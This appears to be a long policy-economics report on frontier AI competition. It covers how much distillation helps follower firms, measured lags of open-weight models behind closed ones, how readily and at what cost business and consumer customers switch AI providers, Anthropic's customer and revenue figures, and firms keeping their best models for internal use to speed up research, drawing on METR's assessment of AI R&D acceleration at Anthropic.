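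Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. For models distilled from R1, the saving was several-fold on GPQA but a hundredfold or more on MATH. Savings across a broad range of work look smaller. Olmo 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but does not make up for a tenfold shortage. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. If distillation cut a follower's compute needs to a quarter, a tenfold shortage would become a two-and-a-half-fold one.

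Some skills are also harder to copy than others. A model that works for hours in an unfamiliar computer system has to recover from its own mistakes, which may differ from the teacher's. A record of the teacher's successful sessions contains few examples of such recoveries. Epoch AI therefore expects followers to keep needing their own training environments and reinforcement learning, as well as the engineers and compute to run them.

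### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so most measurements of the lag compare the best open-weight model with the closed models that frontier firms sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI each use an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the software tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 individual tests. Three estimates cover only cybersecurity. They come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI); Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page; and Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers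 find*.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
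| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |

Raschka's and Epoch AI's results are closer than they look, because part of the difference comes from when each measures the lag. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached the score of the current best open model. On 3 December that open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, but it then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period, including the long waits between releases. If an open model appeared with a lag of 64 days and remained the best open model for four months, its average lag over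 that time would be about 124 days, or four months.

The measured lag depends, too, on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six. The lag also followed a noticeably different path over time when *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated an analysis with Epoch AI's index instead of Artificial Analysis's.

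Using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla fitted trends and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla has a stake in the result because it makes open-source software and campaigns for open AI, but its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's.

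The lag varies most between public and private tests, and was almost twice as long on private ones. When a test's questions are public, a developer can train on them by accident or practise on very similar ones. Private tests may also overstate the lag somewhat, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside providers, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Still, Epoch AI and the LessWrong analysis both say that public scores probably overstate the ability of open models, and the LessWrong analysis suggests that the lag in real work may be even longer than on private tests.

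The lag also varies with the kind of work. Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a ranking of website design based on developers' blind votes, but on a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 points on the Elo scale, which means Fable would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. AISI found a difference even within cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

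Researchers disagree about whether followers are getting closer. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was between 6 and 10 months in 2025 and has since shrunk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a large advance by a frontier firm. They found that in each era open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. The overall gap could still grow if frontier firms improved on that first model even faster than followers caught up with it.

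The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in time stays constant. By Mozilla's figures, followers who are 4.4 months behind can do tasks a little over half as long as the leader can. If the leader progressed twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, followers could do tasks only a third as long.

### Why the lag cannot show how much came from distillation

Both sides in the dispute use the short lag as evidence. Anthropic attributes much of the Chinese companies' speed to distillation. The Ministry of Commerce argues that companies that follow so closely, and sometimes lead, must be innovating themselves. The lag is consistent with both explanations because it shows only when a follower reached a score, not how.

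A follower has many other ways to catch up. It can read published research, hire people from the leading firms, buy more chips and benefit from the falling cost of training. It also gains from knowing that something is possible. After DeepMind announced in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a system that came fairly close to it before DeepMind published the details. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users.

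A short lag is also possible without any suspicion of copying. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024, according to Raschka, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies have accused Meta of copying. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days behind. Moonshot's alleged distillation could explain the gap between Ergo and Kimi, but so could differences in the two companies' researchers, methods and experience making such models.

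The text that models write provides more direct evidence. Researchers look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and compare them across models. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to text from Gemini. But the internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another's phrasing without its developer intending it. A writer at Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this method, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models had learned from DeepSeek's.

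To measure the effect of distillation, someone would have to train two copies of the same large model with the same compute, one with a frontier model's answers and one without. Universities have done this with small models, but the companies that could do it at the frontier have not published such an experiment. The next best evidence would come from frontier firms successfully cutting off a follower's access to their models. If that follower then fell further behind while other followers did not, the added lag would suggest how much it had relied on those models.

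### Can a follower overtake the leader?

A follower that only imitates will stay behind as long as the leader keeps improving. If it copies a model perfectly but takes *d* months to collect answers, train and release its own version, it will have the ability that the leader had *d* months earlier. If the leader's ability doubles every *h* months, the follower must multiply the ability it copied by 2^(*d*/*h*) through its own work to catch up. With Mozilla's values of *d* = 4.4 and *h* = 5.5, that factor is 1.74. Epoch AI's example of a training run takes three months, so *d* cannot easily fall close to zero.

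In Mozilla's data, the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If open models and the leading models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But a follower can improve faster than the leader because it has better models to learn from. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so its growth should slow to the rate its own research can sustain.

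Distillation can still produce a student that is better than its individual teachers. In Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment, ten models of the same size each classified about 58.9 percent of the sound slices correctly, and averaging their predictions raised the figure to 61.1 percent. A single student that learned from the average reached 60.8 percent. The agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and a company that did so might similarly combine the strengths of all four.

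A follower can also train its student on only the teacher's best answers. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30 percent of attempts, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. When software can recognise the correct answer, the follower can train on that answer alone, and its student may end up succeeding more often than the teacher. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

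Followers have so far taken the lead only on particular tasks. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 came out ahead on tests of writing programs and researching the web, but on a test of real software-engineering problems it scored 81.2 against Claude Fable 5's 86.6. Most of these results come from the developers. scaling01 agrees that K3's scores make it look level with the American frontier, but does not think they settle the question. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot had said it would publish them at the end of July, which would put K3 level with the best closed model of late April, about six weeks before Fable 5 came out. So even if Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, K3 did not match Fable overall.

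Epoch AI thinks a follower can reach the front only through its own innovations, and it doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute will innovate faster than the leaders. Any innovation they make is also easy to copy, especially if they publish it with the model's weights. They would have a better chance with as much compute as the leaders, which a few more years of Chinese chip production might give them. But the leaders can use more copies of stronger models to speed up their own research.

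Copying also reduces the reward for being first. A firm that spends $5 billion on research may have only a few months to charge for abilities that nobody else offers, and if that period became too short, it would have less reason to spend the money. It can lengthen the period by selling its best model later or only to customers it trusts, because rivals need access to a model to distil it.

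## Can customers of AI firms leave, and does it matter if they do?

Followers match the frontier firms' scores within months, but that restrains a frontier firm only if its customers switch to a follower, or can credibly threaten to, and if losing them hurts the firm. Facebook's users were part of its product, so each one who left made the service slightly worse for the rest. If a company stops using Claude, the model works just as well for everyone else, and Anthropic mainly loses the revenue.

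Most of that money comes from businesses. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and about 80 percent of it came from companies that pay according to how much they use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the prospectus that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.)

OpenAI has many more users than Anthropic, but Benedict Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* reports that only 5 percent of ChatGPT's users were paying in early 2026. A free user who leaves costs OpenAI no subscription revenue and saves it the expense of answering. But OpenAI has begun to sell advertising, partly to cover the cost of people who don't pay, and advertisers pay for an audience. A chatbot funded by advertising depends on its users much as Google's search engine does. OpenAI is therefore coming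 to depend on both its audience and its paying customers, while Anthropic depends mostly on paying customers.

### How readily customers change models

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about every twelve months. Over the same period, the number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453 as more developers entered the market. The OECD also tracks which models perform best at each price, and finds that models stay on that list for only a few months.

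Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because costs fell too, and even a monopolist usually lowers its price somewhat when its costs drop. Customers' bills may not fall even when prices do. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and a task that takes five times as many tokens at a fifth of the price per token costs the same.

Records of what customers bought are more informative. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. The most popular model on OpenRouter usually held first place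 for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten leading models in December had existed in February, and together they had a fifth of the market in August.

Data from OpenRouter probably overstate how easily customers switch. The service is designed to make models interchangeable, so it attracts developers who want to switch. Three of the four researchers also work for Microsoft or Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

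Customers who change models often stay with the same supplier. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which used earlier OpenRouter data, found that new models won most of their users within weeks, some by taking them from rivals and others by bringing in new demand. Demirer and colleagues found that each new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly displaced the previous Sonnet. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately reducing the use of other models. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. More than 80 percent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Its customers replace their models about twice a year and could compare suppliers each time, so Anthropic has to keep releasing better models.

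Customers could threaten to leave more credibly if they already used several models (multihoming), but the evidence on how many do so conflicts. Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders in May 2025. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80 percent said their organisation used more than one, and 38 percent said it used at least four. But only 0.5 percent of the people contacted responded, and all the respondents were on a Harvard mailing list about digital technology. In the usage records, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several rose from about a quarter to about half in two years, but most of those firms still gave one model over 90 percent of their work.

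Both results can be right. In one company, some employees may chat with ChatGPT and others with Microsoft's Copilot, while a single program sends millions of requests to Claude. The survey would count several models there, and the usage records would show one. Azure did not sell Anthropic's models during the period, so an Azure customer that bought Claude elsewhere would also have looked loyal to one model. To have bargaining power, a firm needs a second model that it has tested well enough to take over. Giving that model 5 percent of the work may be enough, so the firm does not have to split its work evenly.

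Customers react to price less than one might expect. Many companies run the same open-weight model on their own computers and sell access to it, so Demirer and colleagues could estimate how much business a provider loses when it charges more for it than others do. Their preliminary estimate is a price elasticity just above one, which means that a provider that raises its price by 10 percent loses slightly more than 10 percent of its use, and its revenue barely changes. Sellers of identical goods would normally lose much more. However, the estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, and customers who ignore those may still react over several months.

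Customers show the same caution when choosing between open and closed models. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30 percent. Some customers probably distrust the scores, with good reason, because followers' models do worse on private tests than on public ones. Others may not have looked at the alternatives. The kind of work also matters. Programmers mostly buy models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play choose much weaker ones, so a frontier firm has little hold over those customers.

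### What it costs to leave

A chatbot's memory of past conversations gives people a reason to stay, but Evans thinks most people use chatbots too little to benefit from it. OpenAI also wants people to use their ChatGPT accounts to reach other services, such as shops and property listings. That could create a network effect in which users and developers attract each other. Evans doubts that it would lock anyone in, because connecting to both ChatGPT and Gemini would take a developer less work than writing an app for both iPhone and Android.

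Switching suppliers is harder for businesses once agents work inside their systems. A company that switches must rewrite instructions, grant new permissions, repeat its security review and check that the new agent doesn't fail in ways the old one didn't. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 54 percent of the enterprise coding market. It argues that companies have built the agent so deeply into how they test and release software that they would keep it even if a rival had a better model. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months and that switching costs last longer. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, is less sure that Anthropic has reached this position, and lists becoming almost impossible to replace among the things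 the company still has to do.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one supplier's agents, and a rival offers to do the same work for 30 percent less. Switching would save $25,000 a month, so if the move costs $400,000 in engineering and testing, the company would need 16 months to recover the money. The best offers last only a few months, so the old supplier will probably have matched the rival's price long before then. Rapid turnover at the frontier is usually a sign of strong competition, but it can also give customers a reason to stay with their current supplier and wait.

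AI may itself make it easier to switch providers, because much of the work of connecting an agent to a company's software is programming, which coding agents do well. Security approval is harder to speed up. The OECD warns that security worries could make switching harder as agents gain access to more of a company's systems, and could favour large technology firms that sell a model bundled with software to protect it.

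For consumers, default placement may matter more than any of this. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, Android phones and office software, and Microsoft sells Copilot with Word and Excel. Evans argues that most people cannot tell one chatbot from another, so which one they use depends on brand and distribution. He says this explains why Gemini and Meta AI were gaining share quickly. He likens ChatGPT to Netscape, the early web browser that lost its lead after Microsoft began to supply its own browser with Windows. Defaults can be strong, judging by the Google users who stayed with Google when Allcott and colleagues offered them a choice of search engine. If Evans is right, OpenAI could lose much of its audience without many people deciding to leave. That would check OpenAI's power but would benefit Google, which still draws strength from the users it gained through search.

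Cloud contracts also tie companies in. Large companies often promise to spend a minimum amount with Amazon, Google or Microsoft for a discount, and models they buy through that cloud can count towards the total. In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, 53 percent of organisations used only one cloud provider. Such a company can easily swap Claude for another model that its provider sells, but it may hesitate to switch to a model that its provider doesn't sell. According to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners. Those partners sell rival models to the same customers.

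Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, and the company has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum payment over several years. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter. Anthropic has committed far more to its cloud suppliers, and it must pay much of that money no matter how little its customers use.

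### When users left in protest

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT almost overnight. Many people had grown attached to the older model's manner, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Leaving would not have helped those users, because no rival had GPT-4o's parameters. People who prefer an open-weight model can keep running it even if its developer withdraws it.

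A larger protest began at the end of that month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of Defense just after the government's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's American app store. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company added wording against the surveillance of Americans but kept the contract. OpenAI employees had also objected, so customers were not solely responsible for the change.

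The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who had only shared its messages. If 1.5 million people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, or about 1.4 percent of its revenue at the time. Like the 2021 protest against WhatsApp, the boycott did not reverse the main decision, but this time people could switch services without persuading their friends to switch too.

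Companies have complained more about cost than about principles. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that many were shocked by their AI spending and that some were talking about moving to cheaper models. Altman called the concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic kept growing despite the backlash, with more revenue in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. But by the payments company Ramp's count, Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in business customers, which suggests that a leader in this market can lose its place without a boycott.

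### Who supplies the money

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed picture of any frontier firm's customers. The table combines figures from Sacra and from *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The averages are calculated from those figures. The five largest customers are also included in the group below them.

| Anthropic's customers | Number | Share of revenue | Average payment |
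|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 5 | About 25% (January to September 2026) | About $1.7 billion in nine months |
| All paying $100,000 a year or more | Over 11,900 | 74% (year to September 2026) | About $2.2 million a year |
| All others | About 40 million | 26% (year to September 2026) | About $230 a year |

On average, one of the larger customers brings in the same revenue as 9,600 of the smaller ones. Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated at the top. In 2025, according to McEachran, two customers not named in the prospectus each supplied 12 percent of revenue, but none supplied more than 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic still expects to earn much of its revenue from a few customers, and warns that some of them may supply a larger share.

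Customers who stay have been spending far more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, was about 900 percent. A firm with that rate could lose half its customers in a year and still grow, provided the rest increased their spending as its customers have so far. Customers' bills are also still small relative to their expenses. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but this was less than 0.1 percent of their expenses in the third quarter, as Fried reports. A 50 percent price rise would add less than 0.05 percent to their costs, which is too little to justify a difficult migration. As their bills grow, they should become more interested in cheaper models.

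Needing revenue can also make a firm tolerate customers it ought to refuse. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think much of this came from distillation. If so, rivals were paying Anthropic for outputs they could use to train competing models, and shutting them out would have reduced its sales shortly before it offered its shares to the public.

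Investors have supplied more money than customers have. By the end of June Anthropic had raised about $140 billion and still held about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. In its public offering, which closed on 20 November, 1.127 billion shares were sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The total was $93.5 billion before fees, more than two and a half times what customers had paid in the year to September. Not all of it was new money for research, because existing shareholders were also selling, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI relies on investors too, since it planned to spend about twice its revenue on compute in 2026.

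### How much leverage customers have

One ordinary user has almost no leverage over an AI firm. If a person who pays Anthropic $230 a year leaves, the company loses less than a hundred-millionth of its revenue, and the service doesn't get worse for anyone else. Leaving is easier than it was on Facebook, because the user doesn't leave friends behind, but it also doesn't lead other users to quit.

A large customer has much more bargaining power, although how much depends on the supply of chips. A customer that provided 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter would have paid it about $850 million. If that customer had left, Anthropic could have given the freed capacity to other customers, because compute was scarce, or cut back on expensive short-term rentals. Facebook was similarly protected from Unilever's boycott. If chips become plentiful, Anthropic will still owe its suppliers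 their minimum payments, so a customer of that size could bargain hard.

Companies that build applications on a frontier model have an extra advantage, because they can move all their users to another model at once. Evans observes that people who use an application don't know or care which model runs it. Press reports in 2025 named Cursor among Anthropic's biggest customers, and Cursor can now offer programmers its own model, Composer, in place of Claude. Few customers could do the same, but many could move their users to an open-weight model for easier tasks and keep the frontier model for the rest.

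Customers could certainly stop a firm like Anthropic if they all left, and a much smaller group could hurt it. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion on revenue of about $33 billion, according to Sacra. With a tenth less revenue and the same costs, the loss would have been about $4.6 billion. Anthropic could cover that from its reserves for years, but investors would probably react sooner. Its initial public offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That is about 42 times its revenue for the year to September, so most of its value depends on future sales. If departures convinced investors that growth was ending, Anthropic would have to pay more for capital and could afford less compute. Its next model might then be worse, causing more customers to leave.

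This is the closest thing in AI to the unravelling of a network such as MySpace, but it works through the cost of capital and takes longer. It also requires customers to have an alternative. They can punish Anthropic for a high price or an unreliable service by moving to OpenAI or Google. They have much less power over anything all three firms do, except in work for which an open-weight model is good enough.

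## What changes if a firm keeps its best models for its own use?

Customers can stop paying an AI firm, and rivals can train their own models on its models' answers (distillation), but only while the firm sells access to those models. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept its best model for its own staff, a practice called internal use, neither check would apply to that model, and the firm could still benefit from it. The thesis that frontier AI escapes the earlier limits on dominance is therefore most likely to be right in this case.

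### How a private model could lengthen a lead

The most valuable internal work for these models is probably AI research. Researchers at frontier firms write code, run experiments, watch training runs for faults and interpret the results. When a model takes over part of this work, the same people can test more ideas in a month. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a more capable model adds research labour to the firm's total research effort, and that effort produces a still more capable model.

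The loop is weakest where labour turns into effort, because experiments also need compute. Suppose total effort were the square root of the product of labour and compute. If a firm's agents quadrupled its research labour while its compute stayed the same, its effort would only double.

A firm with a better model can sell it immediately, which brings in the most revenue but lets rivals start copying it, or use it privately first and sell it later. If followers need four months after a release to match a model, and the firm uses that model privately for three months before releasing it, followers reach the same level seven months after the firm did. Published estimates of the lag between open and closed models measure from the release, so they would miss the three months of private use.

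The firm can also sell the model only to chosen partners, which brings in some revenue and leaves fewer people able to copy it. Or it can keep the model to itself and rely on money from older models, investors or another business.

A firm that keeps a coding model private also denies rivals some help with their research, because their programmers could use the model to speed up their own work if it were on the market.

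### Why a lead of a few months could come to matter more

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years, and their products were fairly interchangeable. But that month Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

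As with followers that copy released models, a leader whose capability doubles every *h* months is 2^(*d*/*h*) times as capable as a rival *d* months behind on the same path.

| Rival's lag | Leader's capability doubles every | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

At roughly today's pace, customers may hardly notice a four-month lead. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make a model sixteen times as capable as its rivals. That figure depends on how capability is measured, however. A model that can complete tasks sixteen times as long is not necessarily sixteen times as useful, let alone sixteen times as powerful.

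The argument depends on when each firm's research speeds up, as the last row of the table shows. If research sped up fourfold at both firms at the same moment, the rival would do four months' worth of catching up in one month, and the gap would stay at two. The lag stays at four months only if each firm's speed depends on its own best model, so that the rival gets each speed-up four months after the leader. Selling a model brings the speed-ups closer together, because rivals can use it in their research, whereas keeping it private helps preserve the delay. Internal use may therefore stop a lead from shrinking as progress accelerates, as well as hide it.

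Cotra expects the largest gaps if a firm is ahead around the time of what she calls AI research parity, roughly when AI systems can do AI research as well as the people who do it now. Other firms' models might then be useless as a defence against the leader's, and governments would have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". She also thinks it plausible that a firm with exclusive use of such a system could develop weapons that threatened the US military. She has proposed rules to prevent this, including one against keeping models private. She says repeatedly that the outcome depends on how fast progress becomes. If AI speeds up research only modestly, a lead of a few months would give a firm little more advantage than it does now.

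### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

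METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

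Other reasonable ways of analysing the same tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other firms' are.

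*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, such as from buying more chips, did not explain the faster rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. They had not expected such a large speed-up so soon, and all of them now think that a firm will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

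Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The results from Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Competition authorities and customers, who normally judge a firm by what it sells, would have learned too little from the released models.

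Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But the redactions covered its analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that nothing obvious would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

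A few months earlier, in a report published in August 2026, Anthropic had more cautiously told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the indicators in the private version.

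The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at that rate and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on either METR report, thinks it has. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

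METR's work supports the first part of the mechanism, that internal models speed up research. But METR compared one firm's pace only with its own earlier pace, so the work cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI and Google.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's figures suggest that at least one rival is using its own models in the same way. OpenAI published them in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November sequel with the same main title. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour.

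The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The November report put the figure at $2,400. That fourfold rise fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the November rate, one researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI over 250 working days. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth in a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI spends less to run the models than it charges for them, but when chips are scarce, it could instead sell much of the capacity its researchers use.

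OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeed, because greater use does not by itself mean faster progress. It reported in November that in October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

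People still direct much of the work. In the September figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It also warns that the tasks AI cannot do will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that compute may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in 2026 than in 2025, but it also had far more compute, so the agents do not account for the whole increase.

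### Models for chosen partners

Firms have limited access to their best models before, and in two cases involving OpenAI the delay gave no one a lasting lead. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest one, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text at scale. Two researchers from Brown University built a similar model by August, and OpenAI released the withheld model in November. A later delay was commercial. In early 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, ran GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot for about five weeks before OpenAI offered the model to anyone else.

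Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a more important case. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. It cited cybersecurity as the reason. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software that attackers could have exploited. Early access let the companies that maintain this software find and repair the flaws before others had the same tool.

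The partners received a much stronger model than the public could buy. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 87 hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, was about 12 hours. The estimate is rough because it is converted from a score on a general index, but even half that improvement would have been large for two months.

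The OECD treats the restricted release of Mythos as a competition problem. It warns of foreclosure, in which a supplier can shut companies out of a market by choosing who gets something they all need to compete. If a large security company can use Mythos and a small one cannot, the large company can offer its clients better protection without building anything better itself. Its clients have a new reason to stay, which the OECD calls an implicit switching cost. The OECD sees the same danger in cloud computing, operating systems and finance, where the firms most likely to receive early access are already large.

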